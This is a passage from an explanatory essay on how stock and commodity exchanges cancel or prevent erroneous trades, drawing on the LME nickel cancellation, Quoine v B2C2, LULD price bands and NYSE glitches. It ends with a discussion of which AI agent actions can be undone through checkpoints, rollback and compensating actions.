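Immunity from lawsuits is hard on anyone whom an exchange really has deceived. But an official with half an hour to rule could hardly do the job if the losing side were likely to sue. The immunity also gives exchanges less reason to avoid careless harm. Nasdaq could have prevented DL Capital's loss by keeping the stock halted for another 35 minutes, until it had decided what to cancel.

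A losing trader can still appeal within the exchange and then possibly to the SEC and the courts. Nasdaq argued that DL Capital should have gone to the SEC first, but the judges did not need to decide that point. Fog Cutter Capital went to the SEC after the NASD removed its shares from Nasdaq. When the SEC refused to help, an appeals court considered whether that refusal was arbitrary, according to FindLaw's *Fog Cutter Capital Group Inc. v. Securities and Exchange Commission*. Such a review can correct a bad ruling, but it is not a claim for damages, and it would come far too late for a trader who needed to know within minutes which shares it owned.

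The immunity covers only regulatory work. The lawyer Ho (2018) reported that in December 2017 the same appeals court allowed investors to sue several exchanges over special data feeds and other services sold to high-speed trading firms. The exchanges had been acting as businesses when they sold those services.

### The London Metal Exchange cancels a morning's trades

In March 2022 the London Metal Exchange (LME) cancelled trades although nobody had made an error. Nickel for delivery in three months closed at $48,078 a tonne on 7 March, up from just under $30,000 that morning. The exchange had price bands, but it let trades outside them through if the parties confirmed that they meant them. At about 4:49 a.m. on 8 March, its staff suspended the bands because traders were deliberately dealing above the upper limit. The price peaked at $101,365 at 6:08 a.m.

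The danger was that some of the exchange's members could not pay what they would owe at those prices. LME Clear, the exchange's clearing house, guarantees trades as NSCC does for US shares. It collects margin, a deposit in case a member cannot meet its obligations. As nickel rises, members who have promised to sell it at lower prices must deposit more. At 7:24 a.m. LME Clear's head of market risk calculated that, at a price of about $80,000, members would owe another $19.75 billion by 9:00. The Court of Appeal's *Elliott Associates LP & Anor v The London Metal Exchange & Anor* (2024) records that the exchange expected at least five members to default and thought four others were at risk. LME Clear would then have had to buy nickel to close the defaulters' positions, pushing up the price and causing more defaults in what its chief executive, Adrian Farnham, called a "death spiral".

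The LME suspended nickel trading at 8:15 a.m., and at 9:00 more than 20 executives met online to consider four options:

- let the trades stand and collect margin at their prices, which risked the defaults
- let them stand but collect margin at the previous day's closing price, which would have left LME Clear holding too little
- change the prices, which would have bound people to terms they had never accepted
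- cancel the trades

Nobody at the meeting could say when trading had stopped being orderly, so Matthew Chamberlain, the LME's chief executive, chose to go back to the "last known good state", the close on 7 March, and cancel all nickel trades since midnight. The LME announced this at 12:05 p.m. Nickel trading was still suspended, so nobody had been able to resell on the exchange in the meantime, as DL Capital had done on Nasdaq.

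### Discretion compared with a fixed threshold

The LME's rule let it cancel any trade "where the Exchange considers it appropriate" and set no percentage threshold. The parties to the later lawsuit agreed that this meant only in exceptional circumstances, because the rule came from a European directive that required exchanges to be able to cancel trades "in exceptional cases".

Suppose the LME had instead used the 30% threshold that US stock exchanges apply in their largest events, measured from the previous close. It would have cancelled trades above about $62,500 and let the rest stand, and a trader at 5 a.m. could have worked out which trades were safe from cancellation.

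But this would probably not have solved the LME's problem, because a threshold designed to catch mistaken prices doesn't measure whether members can pay. With valid trades at just under $62,500, LME Clear would have had to collect margin at about that price. It had calculated margin calls of $19.75 billion at $80,000 and, in a later estimate, $570 million at the previous close. A straight line between the two gives roughly $9 billion at $62,500. That is more than the record $7.05 billion it had called for on 7 March, when three members missed the first payment deadline.

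The LME cancelled trades made soon after midnight at just under $50,000, about 4% above the close, along with those at $100,000, which was a drawback of its discretion. It also had a conflict of interest, because it belongs to the same group as LME Clear, which would have been in serious trouble if the trades had stood. An official ruling on a mistyped order for shares normally has nothing at stake. This conflict is a stronger objection to the LME's power than the lack of a percentage threshold.

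### Elliott and Jane Street go to court

Elliott, a hedge fund group, said the cancellation had cost it about $456 million in profit. It had bet the year before that nickel prices would rise, and sold during the price spike between 4:23 and 8:07 a.m. Jane Street, a trading firm, claimed about $15 million, according to City AM's *Elliott's appeal over London Metal Exchange nickel shutdown dismissed* (2024).

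British law, like American law, protects exchanges from damages claims over their regulatory decisions, but it makes exceptions for bad faith and breaches of human rights. Judges can also review whether such a decision was lawful. Elliott did not allege bad faith, so its claim for money depended on the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects possessions. It also argued that the LME had lacked the power to cancel, acted irrationally and given it no chance to object.

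The High Court dismissed Jane Street's and Elliott's claims in November 2023. Jane Street replied that traders should have confidence that "trades entered in good faith are respected" (Tobin and Desai, 2023, *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades*), but it did not appeal. Elliott appealed and lost in a unanimous decision in October 2024. The appeal judges pointed out that the law required the LME to have a power to cancel trades after an extreme and rapid price movement, which was what had happened. Lord Justice Males called it "a once in a generation event" (Mining Weekly, *Hedge fund Elliott loses appeal against dismissal of LME nickel lawsuit*).

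The High Court had held that Elliott's agreed trades were not possessions. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because the trades had "clear economic value", but it held that they had always been subject to the LME's power to cancel them, according to Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide*. Using that power therefore did not infringe Elliott's rights. Elliott was not a member of the exchange, but it had accepted the power before it sold any nickel, because it traded through members who had to write the LME's rules into their contracts with clients.

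The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial markets, later fined the LME £9,245,900 for its conduct before the halt, reduced from £13,208,400 because the LME settled early (*Final Notice*, 2025). It was the FCA's first enforcement action against a UK exchange. FOW (2025) reported that only fairly junior operations staff were on duty that night, and that they disabled the price bands without alerting senior managers. The LME accepted that failures in its controls had made the price rise faster. It had therefore helped to create the emergency that justified the cancellation, and its fine was much smaller than the profit Elliott said it had lost.

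### Ether at 250 times the market price

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was its main market maker. On 13 April 2017 its staff changed the passwords on several systems but forgot to update the program that posted Quoine's own orders. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped posting. It sent no warnings because somebody had switched them off. Over the next six days other traders used up most of the remaining orders.

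Two customers had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, from the trading platform Quoine. On 19 April, because the order book was nearly empty, Quoine's software flagged them as customers who might be unable to repay and began automatically buying ether for them at the best price on offer. After using up the cheaper offers, it bought from B2C2, a trading firm. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for its program to use when there were too few orders to calculate a price. The market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold some 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for 3,093 bitcoin. One of the buyers, Pulsar, had only about 13.5 bitcoin in its account.

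The platform settled the trades immediately. When Quoine's staff discovered them the next day, they cancelled the trades and reversed the entries in customers' accounts. By then, B2C2's software had sold slightly under a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Under Quoine's terms of use, filling an order was "irreversible". To defend its cancellations, Quoine relied on a page of risk warnings, posted on its website a month before the trades, which said that it might cancel a transaction "based on an aberrant value". The five judges who heard *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) in the Singapore Court of Appeal all agreed that this warning was not part of the contract, because Quoine had not told customers that their terms had changed.

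The four judges in the majority added that the warning would not have helped Quoine anyway, because they read it as covering prices that the system had miscalculated, and each program here had done what its designers intended. They also thought it would be wrong for Quoine to check other people's trades for reasonableness and cancel those it disliked. US exchanges do something similar when they apply a threshold, but their members have agreed to the threshold in advance.

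### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade?

Quoine's main remaining argument relied on the law of mistake rather than its terms of use. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew of the mistake. If the other side only ought to have known, a court can still set the contract aside, provided that side also behaved unconscionably. But the trades took place around midnight, and nobody at B2C2 knew about them at the time.

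The majority looked to the programmer's knowledge instead. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produced the same output, so the judges could trace its offers to its programmer's choices. They asked whether Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who had designed almost all of the program, knew or should have known that only someone acting under a mistake would accept an offer at 10 bitcoin, and whether he was trying to exploit this. They also considered anything he learned after writing the program and before the trades. A firm that notices a market has broken down therefore cannot leave its program running to profit from other people's mistakes.

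The judges accepted that Boonen had set the fallback price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He had lowered it twice, from a very high number to 50 bitcoin and then to 10, and had not thought in detail about when anyone might trade at it. The morning after the trades, he sent Quoine an urgent email about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine argued that the email showed he recognised a mistake. The majority replied that it showed only what he thought after the trades, and that he would have been unlikely to report the breakdown if he had planned to profit from one.

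They also doubted that the buyers had made the right kind of mistake, which is one about the contract's terms. The buyers had wrongly assumed that Quoine's platform would work properly, which is a mistake about the circumstances of the contract.

Awkwardly, under this test a programmer who thinks carefully about how an extreme price might come to be accepted is at more risk than one who never considers it. The test also depends on the program being deterministic. The judges noted that B2C2's program could not develop its own responses to new conditions. Many AI agents can, so what their developers had in mind would reveal much less about why an agent accepted a particular deal.

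Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought it would have been obvious to any human that something had gone badly wrong. He would have asked what B2C2 would have thought if it had known the circumstances of the trades at the time. A court could then find it unconscionable for B2C2 to insist on keeping the gain once the mistake came to light. The majority rejected as "wholly artificial" a similar approach, in which the court imagines the traders meeting on an exchange floor. The traders had chosen to let programs make their contracts and had not bargained for a chance to review them.

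Mance's approach is close to the SEC's view that a buyer at an absurd price should have been on notice of an error. It seems the fairer approach at 250 times the market price, but it would be much harder to apply at 1.2 times, where a judge would have to guess what a hypothetical trader would have noticed. The B2C2 ruling also came almost three years after the trades, while a published cancellation threshold would have produced the result Mance wanted within an hour.

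Quoine lost on the contract claim and had to pay damages, but the court left the amount to be decided at a later hearing. The trial judge had refused to make Quoine hand over the bitcoin itself, because the price had risen so much since 2017 that handing it over would have caused the company substantial hardship.

Quoine could probably have avoided the dispute with a clause stating clearly that it would cancel any trade at, say, more than ten times the price on other exchanges. The LME's rules gave it the power to cancel trades, and it won in court even though the traders had intended every price they agreed to.

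## Why do US exchanges now prevent bad trades instead of cancelling them?

In February 2011 the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee on Emerging Regulatory Issues advised US regulators to design market rules "on an ex ante basis rather than an ex post basis", that is, to stop bad trades before they happen instead of correcting them afterwards. The committee thought that prices could now collapse just because so many orders arrived so quickly, and that the lack of clear stopping points made traders more uncertain. A published price limit provides a clear stopping point, which cancellation cannot do because officials rule only after the price has fallen.

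Exchanges and regulators followed this advice in stages. They added two checks before each trade, one at the exchange and one at the broker, and then gave up most of their power to cancel trades that had passed the exchange's check.

### Two checks before a trade

The trading pauses of June 2010 were a first attempt at prevention, and the committee found two faults in them. The trade that set off a pause still took place and appeared in the public feed, so one mistaken order could both publish a false price and stop trading in the stock. Trading also stayed halted for at least five minutes, even if buyers returned almost at once. The committee wanted price limits to apply first, with a pause only if buyers or sellers did not return within a short time.

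The exchanges proposed the LULD plan that April to replace the pauses, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019). The SEC approved it as a trial in 2012 and made it permanent in 2019. For the largest companies, the bands are normally 5% above and below the stock's average price over the last five minutes, and for most others they are 10%.

Take the fund that meant to sell at $19.90 but sent a market order by mistake. If the stock belongs to a large company and has averaged $20, it can trade only between $19 and $21. The order can use up the bids down to $19 but can't reach the bid at $12. If quotations stay at the edge of that range for 15 seconds, the stock's main exchange pauses trading and reopens it with an auction.

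Price bands limit the price of a trade but not the number of shares, so they would have done little to stop Knight Capital. The Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the SEC adopted in November 2010, is meant to prevent that kind of failure. It bans "naked access", in which some trading firms sent orders straight to exchanges under a broker's name without passing through the broker's systems. It also requires brokers to have controls that help prevent erroneous orders and enforce preset credit and capital limits.

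If a broker lets a fund buy up to $5 million of shares in a day and the fund's program starts sending orders for $100,000 each, the broker's system should reject the fifty-first order, even if its price is normal. The SEC fined Knight for breaking this rule. Knight had such a limit but had not connected it to the software that sent the orders.

The committee supported the rule and wanted similar duties for brokers in futures markets. It also questioned whether a program should sell a large order at prices far below the market without pausing for a person to review it.

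### Why a trade inside the band now stands

For about a decade, exchanges had both price bands and broad powers to cancel trades, and the two could conflict. Suppose a smaller company's stock had averaged $80 and last traded at $80. The bands allowed sales down to $72, but the guideline for an isolated error was 3% from the last trade, so officials could cancel a sale at $77.60 or less. Someone who bought at $75, a price the bands allowed, could still lose the shares half an hour later.

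Commenters had pointed out this problem when the exchanges proposed the bands, and two asked for a presumption that trades inside the bands would stand. The exchanges agreed that preventing clearly erroneous trades would be a "key benefit" of the plan, but they wanted to see how the two systems worked together first, according to the SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2022). The SEC had approved the cancellation rules of September 2010 as a trial of a few months, but the exchanges kept extending the trial until it had lasted 12 years.

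The SEC's order of 1 September 2022 made those rules permanent and removed most of the conflict. During regular hours, a trade inside the bands now stands. This was easier to accept because the bands were already permanent and the exchanges had stopped doubling the bands' width in the first 15 minutes of the day. With doubled bands, a smaller company's stock could have traded 20% away from its average price, and the exchanges could not have cancelled the trade.

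The change increased protection for some stocks and reduced it for others. For a large company's stock at $20, the old guideline was 10% and the band is 5%, so the exchange now blocks some trades that officials would once have let stand. Owners of expensive shares in smaller companies lost the most protection, because it now starts at 10% instead of 3%.

The exceptions cover cases in which the bands did not apply, did not work or started from the wrong price. The plan does not normally cover trades in the opening auction on a stock's main exchange, so officials can review those, in addition to the cases already described involving rights, warrants, system faults and halts. The exception for a wrong reference price is limited to new issues, company reorganisations such as stock splits, and stocks that reopen after a pause without an auction.

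### The opening auctions that NYSE missed

The change took effect in October 2022, and the first large test came less than four months later. On the evening of 23 January 2023, NYSE staff switched on a backup trading system for maintenance. When they finished, they sent the shutdown commands to the main system, which was already off, and left the backup running. An automatic check failed at about 11 p.m., partly because the backup was still on. Staff attributed the failure to the unfinished maintenance and marked the check as passed. The SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2026) describes what happened next.

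For part of the night both systems ran at once. The backup sent the public data feed empty quotations, with a price and quantity of zero, for 2,824 securities. NYSE's main system treated any stock with a quotation as having already completed its opening auction, in which the exchange matches waiting orders at a single price. Staff noticed the backup was running, shut it down at 1:48 a.m. and restarted the main system, but they didn't know about the empty quotations. The restarted system received the false information again.

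At 9:30 a.m. NYSE therefore skipped the auction in 2,824 of its 3,421 securities and went straight to ordinary trading. Its system cancelled orders meant only for the auction and matched the remaining orders. One company's share price swung by more than 27% within milliseconds.

Price bands could not stop this, because the plan normally sets a stock's first bands from its opening trade. No bands applied to that trade, and NYSE kept trading without them until they came back to it through the public feed. In 84 securities, the first trades were so far from prices elsewhere that the bands were set at the wrong levels and soon led to trading pauses. NYSE told its members at 9:48 that all its systems were working, and discovered the missed auctions at about 10:09.

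NYSE then cancelled about 4,341 trades in 251 securities without waiting for complaints. According to its statement, reprinted in Markets Media's *Resolution of NYSE Opening Auctions Technical Issue* (2023), NYSE cancelled trades that took place after 9:30 but before the bands arrived, at prices further from the reference price than the LULD percentage. These were roughly the trades that working bands would have blocked.

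Under those conditions, a trade made once the bands were in place stood even if the bands were wrong. Suppose a large company's stock was worth $50 and its first sale was at $40. NYSE would cancel that sale, but the new bands would run from $38 to $42, and a sale at $41 a moment later would be final even though it was 18% too low. The exception for a wrong reference price would not apply, because the stock was neither new nor reopening after a pause.

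NYSE also marked about 1,369 trades in the 84 paused securities as aberrant, which removed them from the day's official highs and lows. Another exchange, MIAX Pearl, reviewed its own trades from the same moments and let them all stand, and nobody could appeal that decision (Mondo Visione's *MIAX Pearl Equities Clearly Erroneous Execution Review Of Multiple Trades* (2023)).

The cancellations left some traders with positions they had taken in response to trades that no longer existed, as the lawyer Gary DeWaal pointed out in Katten's *Bloomberg speaks with Gary DeWaal on NYSE glitch implications* (2023). NYSE has a separate remedy for such losses, Rule 18, which lets members claim money when a fault in its systems causes an order to execute wrongly or not at all, according to BNN Bloomberg's *NYSE gets wave of sell orders unleashing stock market chaos*. The rule can help someone whose auction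 order never traded and who therefore has no trade to cancel. NYSE paid more than $5.77 million to members that claimed for trading losses from the failure. In March 2026 it also agreed to a $9 million penalty, which went to the US Treasury, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

The SEC faulted NYSE for having no written procedure to check whether its auctions had run. NYSE now monitors this, and staff need a second person's approval to mark a failed check as passed.

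### Berkshire Hathaway at $185 and at $741,971

On 3 June 2024, a fault in the public data feed produced two sets of bad trades in the same stock. NYSE cancelled one set and refused to cancel the other.

A subsidiary of NYSE runs the feed for stocks listed on NYSE's exchanges, and that morning it was introducing new software. NYSE said that the feed had published wrong price bands, which halted trading in a number of stocks (updates reprinted in Markets Media's *NYSE Equities*). About 40 stocks stopped trading (Bradham, Doherty and Reinicke, 2024, *An apparent NYSE malfunction caused Berkshire Hathaway stock to plunge 99%*). At around 9:50 a.m., about a dozen trades in Class A shares of Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, went through at $185.10, though the shares had closed the previous Friday at $627,400. Fortune (2024) calculated that $925 spent at the lower price would have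 bought stock worth over $3 million.

NYSE cancelled every trade made between 9:50 and 9:51 at or below $603,718.30. That figure is exactly 3% below $622,390, which is close to the price just before the collapse. So NYSE seems to have used the old 3% guideline rather than the 10% that the LULD plan applies to this stock. Trades at $185 were far below both thresholds. The exception for system faults fits the case best, because the bands that should have blocked those trades were faulty.

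The second set of trades was much harder to deal with. *Rulemaking Suggestions in Light of the Events of June 3, 2024* (Galik, 2024) described it to the SEC. Galik is chief executive of Interactive Brokers, a brokerage whose customers included some of the buyers. NYSE halted the stock for nearly two hours but did not cancel the $185 trades until almost 4 p.m. During the halt, the public record therefore still showed $185 as the last price, and many small investors sent market orders, apparently hoping to buy at about that price.

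When trading resumed, there were too few sellers for their orders. The stock reopened at $648,000, about 4% above its earlier price, and climbed to $741,971 in the next 98 seconds. It then dropped by more than $100,000 within seconds and closed at $631,110. Anyone who bought at the top had lost about $111,000 per share by the close.

Interactive Brokers asked the exchanges to cancel the high-priced trades. The exchanges replied that they had no authority to do so, because every trade had been inside the bands. The bands failed to hold the price down because they moved with it. Just after a reopening, the average used to set the bands covers less than five minutes of trades, so a rapid rise in price soon lifts both the average and the bands.

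Galik argued that under the old 3% guideline, officials could have cancelled even trades at the reopening price. That is true if they had measured from the price before the fault. If they had measured from the reopening price of $648,000, only purchases at $667,440 or more would have qualified. If they had compared each trade with the one before it, they might have caught very few. The old rules would therefore have allowed a better outcome, but would not have guaranteed one.

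The buyers had tried to profit from an obvious error, and the exchange would have cancelled their trades if they had succeeded. A limit price of $1,000 on their orders would have protected them completely. But NYSE made their mistake more likely by reopening the stock before it had cleared up the false price. Nasdaq had similarly let trading in Corinthian Colleges resume in 2003 before announcing its cancellations.

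Interactive Brokers took over its customers' trades and lost $48 million, according to Bloomberg's *Interactive Brokers Books $48 Million Loss on NYSE Glitch* (2024). Finance Magnates' *Interactive Brokers Faces $48M Loss Following NYSE Trading Error* reported that NYSE declined to compensate the broker. However, Galik later wrote that NYSE and its subsidiary had paid some firms under Rule 18 after complaints. The people who sold to the market orders at over $700,000 kept their gains.

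Galik wanted exchanges to regain the power to cancel trades inside the bands in extraordinary circumstances, perhaps only if a majority of exchanges agreed. He also proposed narrower bands for stocks above $10,000, of which there is only one, and a reference price that would give weight to the last orderly trade for five to ten minutes after a faulty halt. The last idea seems the most useful because it would have held the price down as the stock reopened. Letting exchanges cancel trades at their discretion would again leave buyers and sellers waiting to learn which of their trades were final.

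### Bands for the night

Overnight trading began on the exchanges at 9 p.m. on Sunday 6 December 2026, as planned (Hürriyet Daily News' *US stock markets launch overnight trading* (2026)). Five exchange groups took part (Randall's *US exchanges launch 23/5 trading in significant shift for markets* (2026)). Their rules allowed them to open at night only once the public data feed was running. When a new exchange, 24X, asked to start earlier, the SEC agreed only to let it start without the feed from late January 2027 if the feed missed its date (SEC's *Order Granting Temporary Conditional Exemptive Relief to 24X National Exchange LLC* (2026)).

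The SEC had approved price bands for these hours on 5 August, after receiving no public comments. Unlike the daytime bands, they stay fixed all night. The floor is 20% below the lower of the two reference prices (the close and the 7:45 p.m. price), and the ceiling is 20% above the higher one. Both must also be at least $3 from their reference prices, or $1 if the stock closed below $1. For leveraged funds, the exchanges multiply both the percentage and the minimum distance by the fund's leverage. The table shows some examples.

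| Official close | Last sale at 7:45 p.m. | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $40 | $32 | $48 |
| $40 | $30 | $24 | $48 |
| $40 (fund with triple leverage) | $40 | $16 | $64 |
| $5 | $5 | $2 | $8 |
| $2 | $2 | None | $5 |
| $0.80 | $0.80 | None | $1.80 |

The bands are very loose for cheap stocks. A $5 stock can lose 60% of its value without reaching the floor, and a stock at $3 or less has no floor. The bands are also loose after bad news. In the second row, a careless buyer could pay $45 for a stock that last traded at $30.

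Nasdaq, speaking for the exchanges, said they chose 20% because the private trading venues already open at night used it. One of these, Blue Ocean, has historically handled about 85% of overnight volume. The exchanges added the second reference price so that the bands account for news that breaks after the close.

When a stock reaches its band, its main exchange may halt trading in it, but the halt is not automatic. Trading then stays halted for the rest of the night, because the exchanges expect too few people to be awake for a reopening auction. Randall also reported that the new session accepts only limit orders, which excludes market orders like those that sold Accenture shares for a cent in 2010.

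Officials can still cancel overnight trades under the older percentages, so the conflict that the 2022 change removed during the day exists again at night. For a $5 stock, the bands allow a sale at any price from $2 to $4, but the seller could still ask officials to cancel it.

This seems a reasonable compromise while the bands are so wide and trading is so thin. Overnight volume was below 1% of the total in August, and the gap between the best bid and offer for S&P 500 stocks is about three times as wide at night as during the day, according to figures Randall cites. But a firm that buys a $40 stock at $35 and hedges overseas must again consider the risk that its purchase will be cancelled, leaving it with only the hedge. The exchanges plan to replace these bands by the end of 2027 with ones that move during the night and may be narrower, which would make such cases less likely.

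### What prevention costs

A price band blocks trades outside its limits whether a mistake or news moved the price. Suppose a company that closed at $40 receives a takeover offer at $60 a share at 10 p.m. The stock is now worth nearly $60, but nobody can pay more than $48 for it before 4 a.m. An owner who needs to sell must wait or accept far less than the shares are worth, and someone who sees the news first may buy from anyone who had left an order to sell at $45. Cancellation avoids this drawback because the stock can trade at its new price, and an official then decides whether the news explains it.

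The exchanges admitted that overnight bands could hold back genuine price changes to some degree. They set the bands to end at 4 a.m. partly to limit this, because companies often publish results in the early morning. They estimated that the bands would affect about one security a day and less than 0.1% of overnight volume. The estimate is based on trades at Blue Ocean, which rejects orders priced 20% or more from its own reference price. The exchanges could not see the rejected orders, so they counted trades at least 18% away instead. The real number could be higher, particularly on nights with important news.

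During the day, the drawback is mostly delay, because the bands move and a pause lets the price adjust. The exchanges and the SEC's economists studied the plan during its trial and concluded that it had reduced volatility. That is fairly good evidence, though the exchanges were assessing their own system.

Prevention also depends on the systems that calculate the price bands, and these can fail. In 2023 a few bad opening trades set the bands at the wrong prices, and in 2024 a software change at the data feed halted trading in dozens of stocks that had nothing wrong with them. Officials who cancel trades can also make mistakes, but they have time to find out what happened before they act.

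The other drawback is that anyone who makes a mistake inside the bands must bear the loss. If a program buys 10,000 shares of a smaller company at $109 when they are worth $100, the firm overpays by $90,000. Before October 2022, it could have asked an exchange to cancel the purchase. Now the seller can rely on the trade at once, and only a check on the order before it left the broker could have prevented the loss.

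## Which actions of an AI agent can be undone?

An AI agent can restore a file if somebody kept a copy, and it can refund a payment, but it cannot take back a message that someone has read. US exchanges can usually cancel a trade within about an hour because share trading has several features that most other agent actions lack.

### What makes a trade reversible

Five features of share trading make cancellation possible:

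- The exchange, both brokers and the clearing house all hold a record of the trade, so nobody has to argue about what happened.
- The exchange knows who the parties are, and they accepted its rules before they traded.
- Settlement normally comes a day later, which leaves time to void the trade.
- The price gives officials a quick test of error.
- The harm is financial, so money can repair it.

Cancellation can fail if even one of these is missing. The cryptocurrency platform Quoine had neither a settlement delay nor an agreed rule about absurd prices, and a price test could not detect Knight Capital's error.

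The table applies the same features to five things an agent might do, assuming a typical case of each.

| Action | Shared record | Known parties who accepted the rules | Delay before it is final | Measurable test of error | Can money repair the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying by card | Yes, at both sides' banks | Yes, under the card network's rules | Usually a day or more | Sometimes, for example a double charge | Mostly |
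| Deleting a file | Only if someone kept a copy | Usually, if all its users work for one organisation | As long as the copy lasts | Yes, by comparison with the copy | Often not, if there is no copy |
| Sending a message | Yes, sender and recipient each have it | No rule lets the sender take it back | A few seconds at most | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Running code on someone else's machine | Partial, in logs that the machine's owner controls | Often no agreement at all | None | Partly, if the owner knows how the machine should behave | Partly |
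| Disclosing private data | No list of who holds copies | No | None | Often, because the owner knows what should have stayed private | Partly |

Of the actions an AI agent can take, a card payment is most like a trade because there is a delay before it settles. Instant bank transfers and cryptocurrency payments lack this delay, so the payer usually depends on the recipient to send the money back.

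Some email services hold a message for up to 30 seconds after the sender presses send. This is like a very short settlement period, but it helps only an agent that spots its mistake almost at once. Code that an agent runs on another person's machine may have changed settings, copied files or contacted other machines before anyone looks. The owner then has to investigate, because the agent usually has no right to go back in and clean up.

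Whether the disclosure of data can be undone depends largely on what the data was. A company can make a leaked password useless by replacing it, which it cannot do with a patient's medical history.

### Restoring, compensating and neither

An action is restorable if the agent can put everything it changed back as it was. It is compensable if a new action, such as a refund, can offset the effect without erasing it. If neither is possible, the action is irreversible.

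Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for restoration. A complete record of the earlier state must exist, the agent must already have the power to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. By that standard, even cancelling a trade does not fully restore the earlier state, because the whole market has seen the trade's price.

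Their standard for compensation is also fairly strict, since its cost must be limited and knowable. A refund with a fixed fee qualifies, but an apology with unpredictable effects does not. They add one class for actions with no effect, such as reading a file, and another for actions that only a person or an outside process can put right.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) has a similar scheme, with a middle class for actions that an agent can only partly compensate. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes what an agent knows from what it has changed. A program can always delete recent entries from an agent's context, the record of instructions and results that the model reads before each decision, but it can reverse only some of the agent's changes to the outside world.

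To find out how common each class is, Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to other software. They judged that 333 have no effect, 31 are restorable, 18 are compensable, 39 are hard to recover from and 115 are irreversible. Irreversible tools make up 57% of the 203 that have any effect.

These labels are only a draft. Sufi later reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed, and settled on a rating for 148 of them. Of those ratings, only 75 matched the original labels, and 67 were more severe. The sample included all 31 tools originally labelled restorable, but Sufi rated only two tools in it as restorable. The ratings differed from the labels partly because of different assumptions about who would see a change and who could reverse it.

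Makers of MCP tools can mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but the standard has no mark for "compensable". Classes based on these marks differed from Waghmare and Sufi's labels for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare.

The same tool can also belong to different classes in different settings. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored text in a plain text box, but Safari did not, and none of the three restored text in an editor with formatting. An agent that closes a tab may therefore do no serious harm or may destroy someone's unsaved writing.

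### How rollback works

Rollback means returning a system to an earlier recorded state, or otherwise undoing what an agent did. It starts with a checkpoint, which is a copy of the system's state saved before anything goes wrong.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) describes a system that saves a checkpoint each time the model is about to make a decision. Each checkpoint contains the agent's context and the state of its workspace, the folder of files in which it works. The system also logs what the model wrote, which tools it called and what they returned.

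Suppose an agent reaches step 40 and concludes that it went wrong just after step 25. It reads summaries of the checkpoints, chooses step 25, and writes a short note about what it has learned. The system then restores the workspace by reversing later edits, bringing back deleted files and removing new ones. It also cuts the context back to step 25 and adds the note, so the agent is less likely to repeat the mistake.

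An undo has to restore the files and the agent's context together. Restoring only the files would leave the context describing finished work that no longer existed, and restoring only the context would leave changes in the files that the agent had no record of making.

The log also keeps the system from repeating actions when it rebuilds the context up to step 25. The system copies the recorded results instead of running the tools again, which would charge a card twice if one of the steps had charged it. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a related safeguard, in which each request carries a fixed identifier and the receiving system records which requests it has completed so that it can ignore repeats. The paper concludes that a local log alone is not enough to deal with effects outside the system.

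Restoring a checkpoint cannot reverse a card charge, because the bank holds the record of the charge. The agent needs a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets the first. The idea comes from databases. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) traces it to *Sagas*, a 1987 paper by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem.

A database normally treats a job as a single transaction, which either finishes or leaves no trace, and it may lock the records involved until the end. A job that runs for hours can therefore keep everyone else waiting. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting long jobs into smaller transactions, *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on, each of which releases its records when it finishes. The programmer pairs each one with a compensating transaction, *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on. If the job fails during *T*₄, the database discards that step and then runs *C*₃, *C*₂ and *C*₁, in that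 order.

A compensating transaction reverses one transaction's change and keeps any changes made since. Suppose a flight has 50 reservations, a transaction *T*₁ adds one, and three other people then book, which makes 54. The compensating transaction *C*₁ subtracts one and leaves 53. Restoring the original 50 would have erased the three other bookings.

For an AI agent, somebody has to decide which action compensates for which. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for relying on a language model to choose, since it might pick the wrong tool or fill in the wrong details. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* proposes that operators specify compensating actions in advance and explicitly permit any action that has none. The agent also needs permission to take the compensating action. For example, a company that lets an agent charge cards may not let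 it issue refunds.

### Undoing a file edit, a card charge and an email

Suppose a furniture shop's AI agent receives an order for one chair at $120 and misreads it as an order for ten. At 10:00 it lowers the number of chairs in the shop's stock file from 12 to 2. It then charges the customer's card $1,200 and emails a confirmation. Before the agent discovers the mistake at 10:10, a colleague adds five tables to the stock file.

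The agent works backwards through its steps, as in a saga, starting with the email. It cannot unsend the email, so it sends a correction. By then the customer may have read the first email and phoned the bank to report fraud, which the correction cannot undo.

Next the agent refunds $1,080. The refund may take several days to arrive, and until then the customer may have less to spend on the card. If the payment company charged a 3% fee and keeps it, the shop loses $32.40.

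The agent saved a copy of the file just before editing it, but restoring the whole copy would erase the five tables. Waghmare and Sufi tested this case with four versions of a text file, and restoring the whole copy destroyed the later work every time. They also tried a three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file to identify who changed what. When the later edit was in a different paragraph, the merge removed only the agent's change. When both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

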